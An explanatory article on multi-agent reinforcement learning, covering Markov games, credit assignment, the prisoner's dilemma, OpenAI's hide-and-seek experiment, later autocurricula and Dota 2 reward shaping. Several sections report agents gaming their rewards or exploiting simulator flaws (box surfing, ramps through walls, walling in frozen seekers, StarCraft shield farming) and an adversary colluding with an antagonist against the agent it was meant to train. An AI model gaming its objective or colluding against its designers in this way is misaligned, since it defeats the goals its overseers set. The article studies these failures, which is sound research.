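# Multi-agent reinforcement learning: how cooperation emerges in simulated environments, and where it departs from what the designers intended

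## What a multi-agent environment is and how its reward is set

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Multi-agent reinforcement learning places several agents in one environment, where each agent's actions affect the others. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) gives fleets of warehouse robots, cars on a shared road and programs that trade in electronic markets as applications. Researchers also use the method to study cooperation. They build a simulated world, decide what each agent is rewarded for, let the agents learn, and observe the resulting behaviour, which sometimes surprises the people who set the reward.

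Each agent has a policy, the rule for choosing its next action from what it has observed. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, trained by making many small changes to its parameters.

### The Markov game

The usual mathematical description of such a world is the Markov game, or stochastic game. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, and in 1994 Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, proposed it as a basis for reinforcement learning with several learners, since the existing theory assumed an environment with no other adaptive agent in it. A Markov game consists of:

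- a set of agents, numbered 1 to n;
- a set of states, each a complete description of the world at one moment;
- a set of actions for each agent;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of every possible next state, given the current state and the actions of all agents together (the joint action);
- a reward function for each agent, which turns the state and the joint action into a number;
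- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

At each step all agents act at once, the transition rule produces the next state, and every agent receives its own reward. The loop repeats until the episode ends. An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over the episode, with the later ones discounted. If r(t) is the reward that the agent receives at step t, then

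return = r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + γ³·r(3) + …

When γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. Littman points out that γ can also be read as the probability that the game continues after the current move.

A single agent in a fixed environment always has at least one best policy. In a Markov game, each agent's expected return depends on the policies of all the agents, so an agent's best policy is often undefined until the others' policies are specified.

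Albrecht and colleagues illustrate the parts of a multi-agent environment with level-based foraging, a small grid world. A simple version could have two robots, A and B, moving on a five-by-five grid that holds a small apple of level 1 and a large apple of level 2. Both robots have skill level 1. Robots next to an apple can collect it if their levels add up to at least the apple's level, so either robot can take the small apple alone, but the large one needs both. The state consists of the robots' positions and whether each apple is still there. Each robot has six actions: four moves, "collect", and doing nothing. The episode ends when both apples are gone or time runs out.

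The remaining part is the reward function, which the designers choose. Suppose A takes the small apple at step 3, the two robots take the large one together at step 10, and γ is 0.9. If the designers give both robots a reward of 1 for every apple, whoever collects it, each robot's return is 0.9³ + 0.9¹⁰, or about 1.08. If they reward only the robots that took part, A still gets 1.08 and B gets 0.35. The grid is the same, but under the second scheme B can gain by racing A to the small apple.

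### What agents observe, what they earn and whom they train with

In the foraging example, both robots observe the whole grid. In many environments, each agent sees only part of the state, such as the squares around it. A policy then does better if it takes the agent's past observations into account, because an apple that was in view five steps ago may still be there. Partial views make the problem much harder. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives a formula for the number of joint policies a brute-force search would have to check. For two agents, each with two actions and two possible observations, there are 16,384 joint policies over three steps and about 4.6 billion billion over five. Practical algorithms avoid this search, but they are not guaranteed to find the best joint policy.

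Rewards fall into three broad types. With a team reward, all agents receive the same number. With opposed rewards, one side's gain is the other's loss. Littman's example is a soccer game for two players on a four-by-five grid, where a player moves one square or stands still, loses the ball by walking into the opponent, and scores one point by carrying the ball into the goal. With mixed rewards, each agent has its own reward, and the rewards agree in some situations and clash in others. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a football team whose players earn a bonus for each goal they score personally. They still gain from winning, but a player in a good position can no longer count on a pass, because the teammate with the ball has a reason to shoot.

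The designers also choose which other agents an agent trains with. These agents may follow a fixed rule or learn too. In self-play, an agent trains with or against current or past copies of itself. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement in which both players use the same parameters, except in half of the games, when the opponent is an earlier saved copy. This keeps the opponents varied.

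Littman's soccer experiment already showed how much the choice matters. He trained four policies for a million steps each. Two used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the return from each action, called the Q-value, and picks the action with the highest estimate. The other two used his minimax-Q, which assumes the opponent will make the most damaging reply and can choose among its own actions at random. For each method, one learner trained against an opponent that moved at random and the other against a second learner of the same design. All four policies won more than 99% of their finished games against a random player. Against a hand-written strategy, the Q-learner trained against random play won 26% and the Q-learner trained in self-play won 76%, which Littman attributes partly to luck. He then froze each policy and trained a new challenger to beat it. The minimax-Q policies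 won 35% and 37.5% of these games, and the Q-learning policies won none. A high score against familiar opponents was therefore very weak evidence of how a policy would do against unfamiliar ones. The same is true of teammates, so researchers run cross-play tests that pair agents from separate training runs.

Training partners also determine what an agent practises. In a designed curriculum, researchers choose the sequence of tasks or reward settings in advance, for example starting with an empty goal and ending with a full opposing team. In an autocurriculum, the sequence arises as the agents adapt and create new problems for each other, as hiders and seekers did in a well-known hide-and-seek simulation.

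### Learning while the others learn

The simplest way to train several agents is independent learning: each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm on its own observations and rewards and treats the others as part of the environment. With Q-learning, an agent that takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′ corrects its estimate as follows, where α is a small learning rate:

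Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·(highest Q in s′) − Q(s, a)]

The term in brackets is the gap between what the agent got and what it expected. Amato explains that if the other agents never changed, this would be a normal single-agent problem with partial information. But they do change, so each agent's environment changes while it is learning, which researchers call non-stationarity.

Independent learning can fail with the large apple. Early in training, B explores at random and reaches the large apple on, say, one attempt in ten, so A's estimated value for waiting there settles near 0.1 and A learns to go elsewhere. By the time B has learned to reach the large apple, A has stopped going there, so B learns that going there is worthless. Each robot has drawn a correct conclusion from its own data, but they never collect the apple. Independent learners cannot distinguish a teammate's random exploration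 from chance in the environment. This is why, in an often-cited 1998 result by Claus and Boutilier, they failed even on a one-step game with two agents and three actions each.

Amato describes one partial remedy, hysteretic Q-learning, which uses a larger learning rate for results that are better than expected than for those that are worse, on the assumption that a bad result may only reflect a teammate's mistake. This optimism is a drawback when the environment itself is random, because a lucky outcome then looks like a reliable one. It is also an open question under what conditions independent Q-learning converges, and to what. The method is still used because it is simple and sometimes performs well in practice.

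At the other extreme, one central controller could choose every agent's actions. This removes the problem of the shifting environment, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Three foraging robots with six actions each have 216 joint actions, and ten would have more than 60 million. A central controller also needs constant contact with every robot, which a search-and-rescue team, for example, may not have.

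Most current methods for teams therefore combine centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm may use all agents' observations and actions, and even the true state of the simulator. After training, each policy runs on its own agent's observations alone. A common form of this has two kinds of network. The actors are the policies, and the critic is a separate network that estimates the expected return. If an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, the algorithm makes that action more likely, and if worse, less likely. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, points out that the critic can take the joint information as input because the critic is not needed after training. In the foraging game, if the critic's input includes B's position and action, the algorithm will not make A less likely to wait at the large apple just because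 B failed to arrive.

The approach assumes a separate training phase in which somebody can collect all this information, which is easy to arrange in a simulator and hard to arrange elsewhere. Agents that must learn during deployment, alongside unfamiliar agents, have to fall back on independent learning.

### Who earned the shared reward

A team reward suits a designer who wants cooperation, since no agent can gain at another's expense, but it carries little information about each agent's contribution. When A collects the small apple while B walks into a wall, both receive 1, and B's learning rule makes walking into walls a little more likely. Such errors tend to average out over many episodes, but they slow learning, and they get worse as the team grows because a larger share of the rewards has nothing to do with any given agent. Working out which agent's actions produced the reward is called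 the credit assignment problem.

The best-known symptom is the "lazy agent". Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, give the example of a two-player soccer team whose reward is the number of goals it scores. One player happens to become the better scorer. The other's shots turn out worse on average, so it learns not to shoot and then gets no practice. This happens even though both players receive the same reward and that reward matches what the designers wanted.

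The researchers saw this happen in their experiments. In Fetch, one of their grid games, two agents carry items from one side of a map to the other, and the team earns 3 points for a pick-up and 5 for a delivery. The agents do best when they alternate, with one arriving at the pick-up point as the other gets back to base. A centralised learner, which chose both agents' actions from both agents' observations, tended towards policies in which one agent worked and the other did nothing. An agent that explores in a narrow corridor gets in its teammate's way, which lowers the team's score.

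Sunehag and colleagues proposed to split the team's Q-value into a sum with one term per agent:

Q(team) ≈ Q₁(agent 1's history and action) + Q₂(agent 2's history and action)

The algorithm compares only the sum with the team reward, but each term is computed from one agent's observations, so it comes to track the rewards that agent's own behaviour can predict. After training, each agent picks the action with the highest value in its own term. Over seven tasks, with ten runs of 50,000 episodes each, these agents clearly beat both the centralised and the independent learners. On the Fetch map with a single corridor, however, a lazy agent still appeared until the researchers made both agents share one set of network weights and gave each a label for its role. Sharing weights caused problems in another game, where one agent's rewards were ten times the other's.

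A sum also has a limit that the large apple makes plain. Collecting is worth 1 if both robots do it and 0 in the other three cases. No pair of numbers for A and pair of numbers for B add up to that pattern, since the value of A's action depends on what B does at the same moment. Later methods allow more flexible combinations than a sum. Others go at the question of credit directly. COMA, a method that Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, asks what the team could have expected if one agent had acted differently while everyone else did the same. As Du and colleagues set it out, the credit for an agent is

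Q(what everyone did) − average of Q over the agent's own possible actions, the others' actions held fixed

where the average weights each action by how likely the agent was to choose it. For B at the wall the two parts are about equal, whatever A has just collected, and B gets no credit.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Giving each agent its own reward makes credit easy to assign but also lets the agents' interests conflict, which a team reward prevents. A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. Du and colleagues extend their football example to illustrate one. The opposing team's manager offers a large sum to the first player who scores an own goal, so every player has a reason to do what is worst for the team.

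The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. A prosecutor questions two prisoners separately and offers each a better deal for testifying against the other. To cooperate, in this game, means to stay silent for the common benefit of the two prisoners, and to defect means to testify for one's own gain at the other's cost. With payoffs that researchers often use, where a higher number is better, the game looks like this (A's payoff comes first):

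| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defection therefore gives A a higher payoff however likely B is to cooperate. B faces the same payoffs, so two agents that each maximise their own payoff both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Other authors use different numbers, such as −1, −3, −5 and 0 in Albrecht and colleagues, but only the order of the payoffs matters for this argument.

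The dilemma disappears if each agent's reward is the sum of both payoffs, as in one of Piche and colleagues' comparison conditions. A then gets 6 for cooperating and 5 for defecting if B cooperates, and 5 for cooperating and 2 for defecting if B defects, so cooperation gives A more in either case. But this is a team reward again, with the same credit problem, and it works only if one designer controls both agents' rewards. The argument for defection also assumes that the agents meet only once. When they play many rounds, each can respond to what the other did before, which changes the calculation.

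### The trained reward and the intended goal

The trained reward is the number the learning algorithm maximises, and the intended goal is what the designers wanted the agents to do. The two often differ, partly for good reasons. In Fetch the goal is delivery, but the designers also give 3 points for a pick-up, because an agent that earned nothing until it stumbled on the whole sequence would learn slowly. Extra rewards of this kind are risky because, as Sunehag and colleagues note, only a small class of them is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

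Specification gaming occurs when agents earn a high score on the reward they are trained on in a way that misses the intended goal. Fetch would allow this if an agent could put an item down anywhere and pick it up again, since two agents could then collect 3 points repeatedly without delivering anything. The actual rules prevent this by making a new item available only after a delivery. An algorithm learns from the reward, not the designers' intentions, so it will settle on a loophole as readily as on the intended behaviour if the loophole yields more reward and exploration happens to find it.

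With several agents, the goal can be hard to write down. The usual measure of how well a group does is the collective return, the sum of all agents' returns. Du and colleagues also consider the return of the worst-off agent, an idea they take from the philosopher John Rawls, and the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality. These measures can rank outcomes differently. If two agents can end up with returns of 10 and 0 or with 4 and 4, the collective return is higher in the first outcome, but the worst-off agent does better in the second.

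Cooperation among agents is different from alignment, which is agreement between the agents' behaviour and what their designers or users want. In the prisoner's dilemma, the designer is the prosecutor, who set the payoffs to get two confessions. If both prisoners stay silent, they cooperate fully with each other, but the prosecutor gets no confessions.

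## Hide-and-seek: six strategies from one simple reward

The best-known example of an autocurriculum comes from OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019), which trained two teams of agents against each other in a simulated playground with movable boxes and ramps. The agents earned points for hiding or for finding the other team, but none for using the objects. Over several hundred million episodes, they still developed six strategies in turn, most of which used the boxes and ramps as tools. The last two depended on a quirk of the simulated physics that the researchers had not foreseen.

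A limit of single-agent training motivated the experiment. Once an agent has mastered a fixed task, it has nothing left to learn until somebody invents a harder one. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) makes the same argument six years later. When an agent trains against opponents that also learn, the task gets harder without anyone redesigning it.

### The playground and its reward

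Episodes run in MuJoCo, a physics engine that computes how solid objects move and collide. Each episode has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, two ramps, and three to nine boxes, at least three of them elongated. Immovable walls and rooms divide the space, and their layout changes between episodes.

At every step, an agent can push itself in some direction, turn, grab the nearest object in front of it, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it, so the seekers cannot move a box that the hiders have locked. An agent observes the objects and other agents in its line of sight and within a 135-degree cone in front of it. It also receives the remaining preparation time and distance readings from 30 range sensors all around it.

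Each hider receives +1 on every step in which no seeker can see any hider, and −1 on every step in which a seeker sees at least one. The seekers receive the opposite. Teammates therefore share the same reward, and one badly hidden hider loses the point for the whole team. An agent that goes too far outside the play area, a square 18 metres wide, receives −10.

An episode lasts 240 steps. The seekers cannot move for the first 96 steps (40%), which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange the objects. Only the remaining 144 steps are scored. If the hiders stay out of sight for all 144, each hider scores 144 and each seeker −144. If a seeker spots a hider after 30 of those steps and keeps it in view to the end, each hider scores 30 − 114 = −84 and each seeker 84.

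These scores leave out discounting, which matters because hiders act during the preparation phase but get no reward until it ends. The researchers set γ at 0.998, so a reward 96 steps away counts for about 83% of an immediate one. With the γ of 0.9 from the earlier example, it would count for about 1/25,000 of an immediate one, and a hider would have almost no reason to move a box at the start of an episode.

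All agents share one neural network, which receives the agent's role as part of its input, so the training is self-play in the strict sense. The learning algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an actor and a critic and limits how far the policy can change in one update. The critic receives the full state of the simulator. When it received only what the agent could observe, training with the same amount of computing never got past the third strategy. Separate networks for each agent also led to all six strategies but needed more episodes. The researchers did not use the extra rewards for intermediate steps that Jaderberg and colleagues had evolved for their Capture the Flag agents.

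### The six strategies

At first the hiders run away and the seekers chase them, both clumsily. After about 25 million episodes the hiders start to build. They push boxes together or against a wall, lock them, and sit inside. The rules have not changed, but chasing is now useless against hiders behind locked boxes.

The seekers took another 75 million episodes to learn to drag a ramp to the shelter, climb it and jump in. This took so long partly because a seeker gains nothing from moving a ramp unless it also puts the ramp in the right place and climbs it, and random exploration rarely produces the whole sequence.

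The hiders then needed only about 10 million episodes to respond. They learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area during the preparation phase, lock them there, and build their fort far away, which seemed to leave the seekers with no usable tool. The hiders already knew how to drag and lock boxes, which probably helps explain how quickly they adapted.

After 380 million episodes in total, the seekers found a way into the fort. They cannot move a locked ramp, but they can still climb it. A seeker brings an unlocked box to the ramp, climbs the ramp, steps onto the box and grabs it. In this simulator an agent can apply a force to itself even when it is not touching the ground, and a box it has grabbed moves with it. The seeker can therefore slide across the playground on top of the box and drop into the fort. The researchers call this box surfing.

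The hiders' last strategy was to lock every box as well as the ramps before building the shelter. This only partly worked, because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of preparation time before they had locked everything. Baker and colleagues give no episode count for this stage.

The order of the strategies supports the claim that the agents set each other's tasks. Seekers have no use for a ramp until hiders build forts, and hiders gain nothing by locking ramps until seekers start using them. The researchers averaged their results over three training runs.

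### Cooperation among the hiders

The shared reward made teammates depend on each other, and the hiders learned to divide the work. When they built a shelter, each often brought a box to the same spot. In a simpler version of the game, one hider pulled the ramp into the room while the other dragged a box out of a corner and passed it to its teammate.

The researchers measured the hiders' teamwork in the final stage, when hiders try to lock as many boxes as they can before the seekers wake up. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider and teams of three locked 36% more, but each hider in a team of three locked, on average, fewer than half as many boxes as a hider working alone. Some of this shortfall is unavoidable, because there are at most nine boxes and some must also go into the fort. The figures are good evidence that the hiders do not simply repeat each other's work, and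 weaker evidence that they divide it efficiently. Because the teammates had trained together, the results do not show how a hider would cooperate with a partner from another training run.

### What the result depended on

Reaching the later strategies depended first on scale. The default setup had a network of 1.6 million parameters and computed each update from a batch of 64,000 ten-step sequences. It reached the fourth strategy, ramp defence, after 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion simulated steps, in 34 hours. (The rounded counts above add up to only 110 million episodes.) Batches of 32,000 needed about as many episodes but more time. With batches of 16,000 and 8,000, the agents did not reach ramp defence within the number of episodes allowed. Researchers limited to these smaller batches might have concluded that hide-and-seek produces little beyond fort building.

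The researchers also varied how much the environment changed between episodes, and counted the strategies that appeared:

| Agents per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Strategies reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | random | none | 4 |
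| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | fixed | none | 2 |

Baker and colleagues conclude that randomisation helps new strategies to emerge, even though it gives the agents a wider range of situations to master. The table fits that conclusion, but most of the difference comes from the walls. Agents reached six strategies in every setting with random walls and in none without walls. Walls are useful in themselves, because a hider who starts from a corner needs fewer boxes for a fort. The comparison does not separate the benefit of having walls from the benefit of randomising their positions.

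Smaller design changes, such as reducing the minimum number of elongated boxes or changing which agents could unlock an object, could also drastically increase the training the agents needed.

The first four strategies also appeared in the simpler version mentioned above, where the playground has one room with one or two doors and agents cannot lock the ramp. There, the hiders defended against the ramp by pulling it into the room before blocking the doors. In another version, the hiders could also earn points by eating food in the middle of the playground, as long as no seeker saw them. They learned to build their forts around the food.

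When the food instead moved to a new place each time a hider ate some, the hiders had to enclose the whole region where it could appear. They learned to do so when the region's sides were a fifth as long as the play area's, and learned three times faster when the sides were a sixth as long. When the sides were a quarter as long, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. The extra reward for a large fort was still available, but the agents had settled for an easier source, as independent learners do when they give up on the large apple.

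### Measuring progress when the reward curve is flat

In most reinforcement learning, researchers can follow progress by plotting the reward. In hide-and-seek, one team's gain is the other's loss, so the curve stays flat whether both teams improve at the same rate or neither improves. A team's reward can even fall while it is learning something new. The hiders' reward kept declining after they had discovered how to defend against surfing.

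Ratings such as Elo, the system used for chess players, solve part of the problem by comparing a policy with its earlier versions. But researchers cannot tell from a better rating whether the agents found a new strategy or improved an old one. Baker and colleagues therefore tracked how far boxes and ramps moved in each phase and how many were locked. The number of boxes locked in the preparation phase, for example, rises when surf defence appears. Researchers have to design such statistics for each environment, usually after watching the agents to learn what to look for.

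In *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs*, Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026) give a clear example of the same problem in a team game. They trained agents on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small StarCraft II battles in which an agent controls each unit. In one battle the agents outmanoeuvred the enemy until a single opponent was left, then played erratically and lost. Their win rate was 0%, so a curriculum based on the score could not have detected that they were close to winning. The researchers instead gave a video of the battle to a model that processes video and text and asked it to choose the next training task. It chose to continue with the same battle, and the win rate rose to about 80%. Across the benchmark, this method produced better curricula than score-based methods and than a version without the video. These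 results come from one benchmark, and the method can't account for anything the video model fails to detect.

### Curiosity and the five transfer tests

Like competition, curiosity-based training, also called intrinsic motivation, can make agents explore without a designed task. It rewards an agent for reaching situations it has rarely seen. Baker and colleagues used a version in which the reward for a state is 0.1 divided by the square root of the number of visits so far, so the first visit earns 0.1 and the hundredth earns 0.01.

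The outcome depended on what counted as a state. When only box positions counted, the agents moved around and pushed boxes a lot. When the researchers added rotation and velocity, or used everything the hide-and-seek agents observe, the agents moved the boxes much less. The full description has so many distinct states that an agent can find new ones without doing anything interesting. A second curiosity method, designed for such complex observations, did only slightly better. In hide-and-seek, nobody had to pick out the relevant features by hand, because an opponent made them relevant. But movement is a crude measure, and the conclusion that hide-and-seek produces more human-like behaviour rests mainly on watching the agents.

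The researchers wanted a measure that did not depend on watching the agents, so they designed five tests with the same kinds of objects. They took a network trained on hide-and-seek, replaced its final layer, and trained it on each test. They compared it with a network trained from scratch and one pretrained with a curiosity reward.

| Test | What the agent has to do | Result of hide-and-seek pretraining |
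|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls and predict how many went each way | slightly worse than curiosity |
| Lock and Return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the start | slightly better than both baselines |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in an order that it has to discover, using ramps to get between rooms | slightly better than both baselines |
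| Construction from Blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | slightly better than both baselines |
| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | same final reward as starting from scratch, but slower learning |

The most telling result is from Shelter Construction, where the reward falls as more rays from the edge of the room hit the cylinder, so the agent has to block lines of sight with boxes. Hiders had been doing almost exactly this for hundreds of millions of episodes, but it gave them no advantage over a network that started untrained.

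The researchers also tested networks saved at each of the six stages. On Lock and Return, which requires memory and navigation, performance rose with every stage, and the final network did 20% better than the first. On the two building tests, a network from the first stage, before any agent had used a tool, did about as well as later ones. On Object Counting, the first-stage network did far better than later ones, which had lost the ability.

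Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills are "entangled", meaning that the network cannot use its fort-building skill outside the situation in which it learned it. They also conjecture that the network did better on three of the tests because it could reuse what it had learned about perceiving objects, whereas the other two required it to reuse skills. There is no direct evidence for either explanation, but both fit the stage-by-stage results. The agents had not just memorised their training games. Without further training, hiders coped with one or two extra ramps, more boxes or up to six hiders, and their reward fell only gradually. Their skills carried over to larger games of hide-and-seek much better than to other tasks.

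### Exploits of the simulated world

Baker and colleagues had believed that ramp defence would be the last stage. According to Quanta Magazine, the team had predicted that the agents would hide, chase and build forts, but had not expected box surfing. OpenAI wrote in its post about the experiment that it had not known the environment supported some of the strategies.

The agents found other exploits. In the first versions of the playground, which had no boundary, the hiders grabbed a movable wall and ran backwards with it forever, out of the seekers' sight. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such incidents, reports that the hiders always won this way, but Packt Hub's summary of OpenAI's list of surprising behaviours reports that they learned it only in rare cases. The researchers stopped it by adding walls and the −10 penalty for leaving the area. The hiders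 also learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle so that it went through the outer wall, out of the seekers' reach. Seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

Whether these exploits count as specification gaming depends on the intended goal. If the designers wanted good hide-and-seek players, box surfing is a success, because the seekers found the hiders and no rule forbade the method. But the researchers' larger aim was for agents to learn physical skills that people would recognise, such as tool use. Box surfing does not meet that aim, because a person standing on a crate cannot drag it across the floor by pushing on themselves.

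Baker and colleagues count box surfing as the fifth of the six stages they offer as evidence for autocurricula, but their discussion also includes it among the unwanted behaviours that future environments should prevent. The total of six therefore depends on a flaw in the physics. Without it, surfing would disappear, and so would the sixth stage, surf defence, which is only useful against surfing. That would leave the four stages the researchers had expected.

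Dharna and colleagues distinguish between gaming an objective and exploiting a weakness in the environment. As an example of the first, they describe early agents on the StarCraft benchmark, whose reward was based on damage to enemy units. Some enemies could regenerate their shields, so the agents let them recover and damaged them again instead of killing them. The reward was flawed because agents could get more of it by not winning. In hide-and-seek the flaw was in the simulated physics, since a surfing seeker really is winning. The distinction matters because a designer has to change the reward in the first case and the physics in the second. The two categories can overlap. The hide-and-seek researchers fixed the endless running by changing both the reward and the physics, and Dharna and colleagues say they could have put it in either category.

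We can sort the behaviours by whether they would still work if somebody corrected the simulator. Forts, ramp use and ramp defence would, but surfing and pushing ramps through walls would not.

Correct physics would not have prevented every unintended strategy. In the food protection variant of the game, seekers earned points by collecting food and hiders lost points when they did. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much food as possible. Instead, during the preparation phase, when the seekers could not move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with elongated boxes. Two hiders pushed while a third followed at a distance, ready to fetch a box without blocking their way out. The strategy breaks no law of physics, protects the food completely, and involves the most elaborate teamwork in the study. Most people would also call it cheating, because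 the researchers froze the seekers to give the hiders a head start, but that intention was not in the rules. Changing the penalty for going near the walls affected how long the hiders took to learn the trick, but they learned it every time.

Box surfing appeared after 380 million episodes, about 270 million after ramp defence. If the researchers had stopped at 200 million, they would have seen no surfing and could reasonably have reported that the agents had settled on ramp defence. A long stretch without an exploit is therefore weak evidence that an environment has none, especially when the opponents are still learning and can make an old flaw useful.

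### Autocurricula since 2019

Baker and colleagues thought that six strategies was probably the limit in this environment, and hoped that richer ones would produce more. Much of the later work has tried to add variety by making the environment part of the curriculum, along with the opponents. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, which chooses both the opponent and the level for each training game. It selects combinations with high regret, the gap between the best possible result and the one the agent achieved.

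In LaserTag, a game in which two agents hunt each other through a maze, MAESTRO at first selected larger mazes with more and more walls. Once stronger opponents joined the pool, it switched to smaller mazes, still dense with walls, where the agents met sooner and more often. This unprogrammed change supports the 2019 finding that learning opponents can drive a curriculum. MAESTRO also adapted the mazes to the agents' skill, whereas the layouts in hide-and-seek were random.

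Letting a learner generate the environment creates a new way for agents to cooperate against the designers' wishes. Dharna and colleagues describe a case from PAIRED, a method that Dennis and colleagues published in 2020. PAIRED trains three learners: a protagonist, whose skill is what the designers care about, an antagonist, and an adversary that designs the tasks. The adversary and the antagonist both earn

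antagonist's return − protagonist's return

The designers meant this to produce tasks that are possible but still too hard for the protagonist. Dennis and colleagues tried it on simulated robots, with an adversary that could apply forces to a robot's joints during an episode. The adversary seemed to recognise whether it was facing the protagonist or the antagonist. It applied stronger forces to the protagonist and made the task easy for the antagonist, so the gap between them grew and the protagonist did not learn. The researchers never established how the adversary told the two apart, but the robots may have begun to move through different states. The reward gave the adversary and the antagonist a shared goal, and they cooperated well at the expense of the protagonist, the only agent that was supposed to improve.

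The failure of the 2019 agents' skills to transfer still draws criticism. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) argues that current autocurricula produce increasingly complex behaviours but not a small set of skills that an agent could reuse and recombine. The argument is theoretical, but it fits the hide-and-seek results on Shelter Construction rather well.

Shared tools can also make agents look as if they are learning from each other. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025), agents in a crafting game were more likely to reach difficult achievements, such as placing a furnace, when several played together. This was because they could skip steps by using crafting tables that others had built, not necessarily because they had learned anything from watching each other. As with the hiders who locked more boxes in larger teams,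 each agent's ability cannot be judged from the group's result alone.

The largest change has been to start with a pretrained model instead of an untrained network, as *AgentGarten* (2026) does in its version of hide-and-seek. One hider arranges the scene, and then one seeker searches it. Both see only video images and act by writing short Python programs. After every round of five games, the hider and seeker each review their own attempts and add lessons to a written playbook, which they consult in the next round. The hiders built a shelter with panels within 20 games, and the seekers used a ramp to cross a wall within 50. In 2019 the same two steps took about 25 million and 100 million episodes.

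The abstract presents this as a large gain in learning efficiency, but the body of the paper warns against reading the numbers as a direct ratio, since the 2019 agents learned everything from scratch and the new ones started with knowledge of what walls and ramps are for. The new agents may well have been trained on accounts of the 2019 experiment too. The comparison also uses only one recorded run with a single agent on each side, so it provides no evidence about teamwork among hiders. It does suggest that most of the 100 million episodes went into discovering that a ramp is useful at all, and that a model with general knowledge can skip that part.

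## Dota 2 and simulated football: reward schedules and staged training

In hide-and-seek, the designers set one simple reward at the start and left the two teams to create tasks for each other. For more complicated games, researchers have usually also planned the order of training by hand. OpenAI gradually changed the reward of OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. DeepMind had simulated humanoid footballers learn to move, then practise drills, then play matches. Both projects also relied on self-play, so it is hard to tell how much the planned order contributed.

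### A shaped reward for Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend their bases, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. Each player controls one hero, who grows stronger by collecting gold and experience. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or some 20,000 decisions per hero, and a team sees only the area around its own units. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained agents for a version with 17 of the 117 heroes. Five copies of a neural network with about 159 million parameters controlled one hero each. The network learned entirely in self-play with PPO, the algorithm from the hide-and-seek experiment, playing 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. Hand-written scripts still handled some choices, such as which items to buy.

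An agent that earned a reward only for winning would have to work out which of its 20,000 decisions had mattered. The designers therefore added rewards for events that players generally consider good or bad, a technique called reward shaping. These are some of the weights:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | every hero on the team |
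| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | the hero who gains it |
| Dying | −1 | the hero who dies |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | the hero who kills |

A kill carries a penalty because the gold and experience it brings already earn a high reward, and the designers wanted to lower the total.

Heroes become so powerful late in the game that the last stages would produce most of the reward. To correct for this, the designers multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. After 30 minutes, a barracks is worth 6 × 0.6³, or about 1.3. They also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward. OpenAI (2018) explained that this keeps the agents from finding "positive-sum situations". Without the subtraction, two teams in self-play could both earn a lot by gathering gold without fighting, a form of cooperation the designers did not want.

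### Team spirit

OpenAI's compromise between individual rewards and a team reward was a weight called team spirit, written τ, which sets how much of its reward a hero shares:

hero's final reward = (1 − τ) × its own reward + τ × the team's average reward

Suppose one hero earns a reward of 10 and the other four earn 0, so the average is 2. At τ = 0.2, the hero who earned the reward ends up with 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, and each teammate gets 0.4. At τ = 1, all five get 2. The total is 10 either way, and team spirit changes only how it is split among the heroes.

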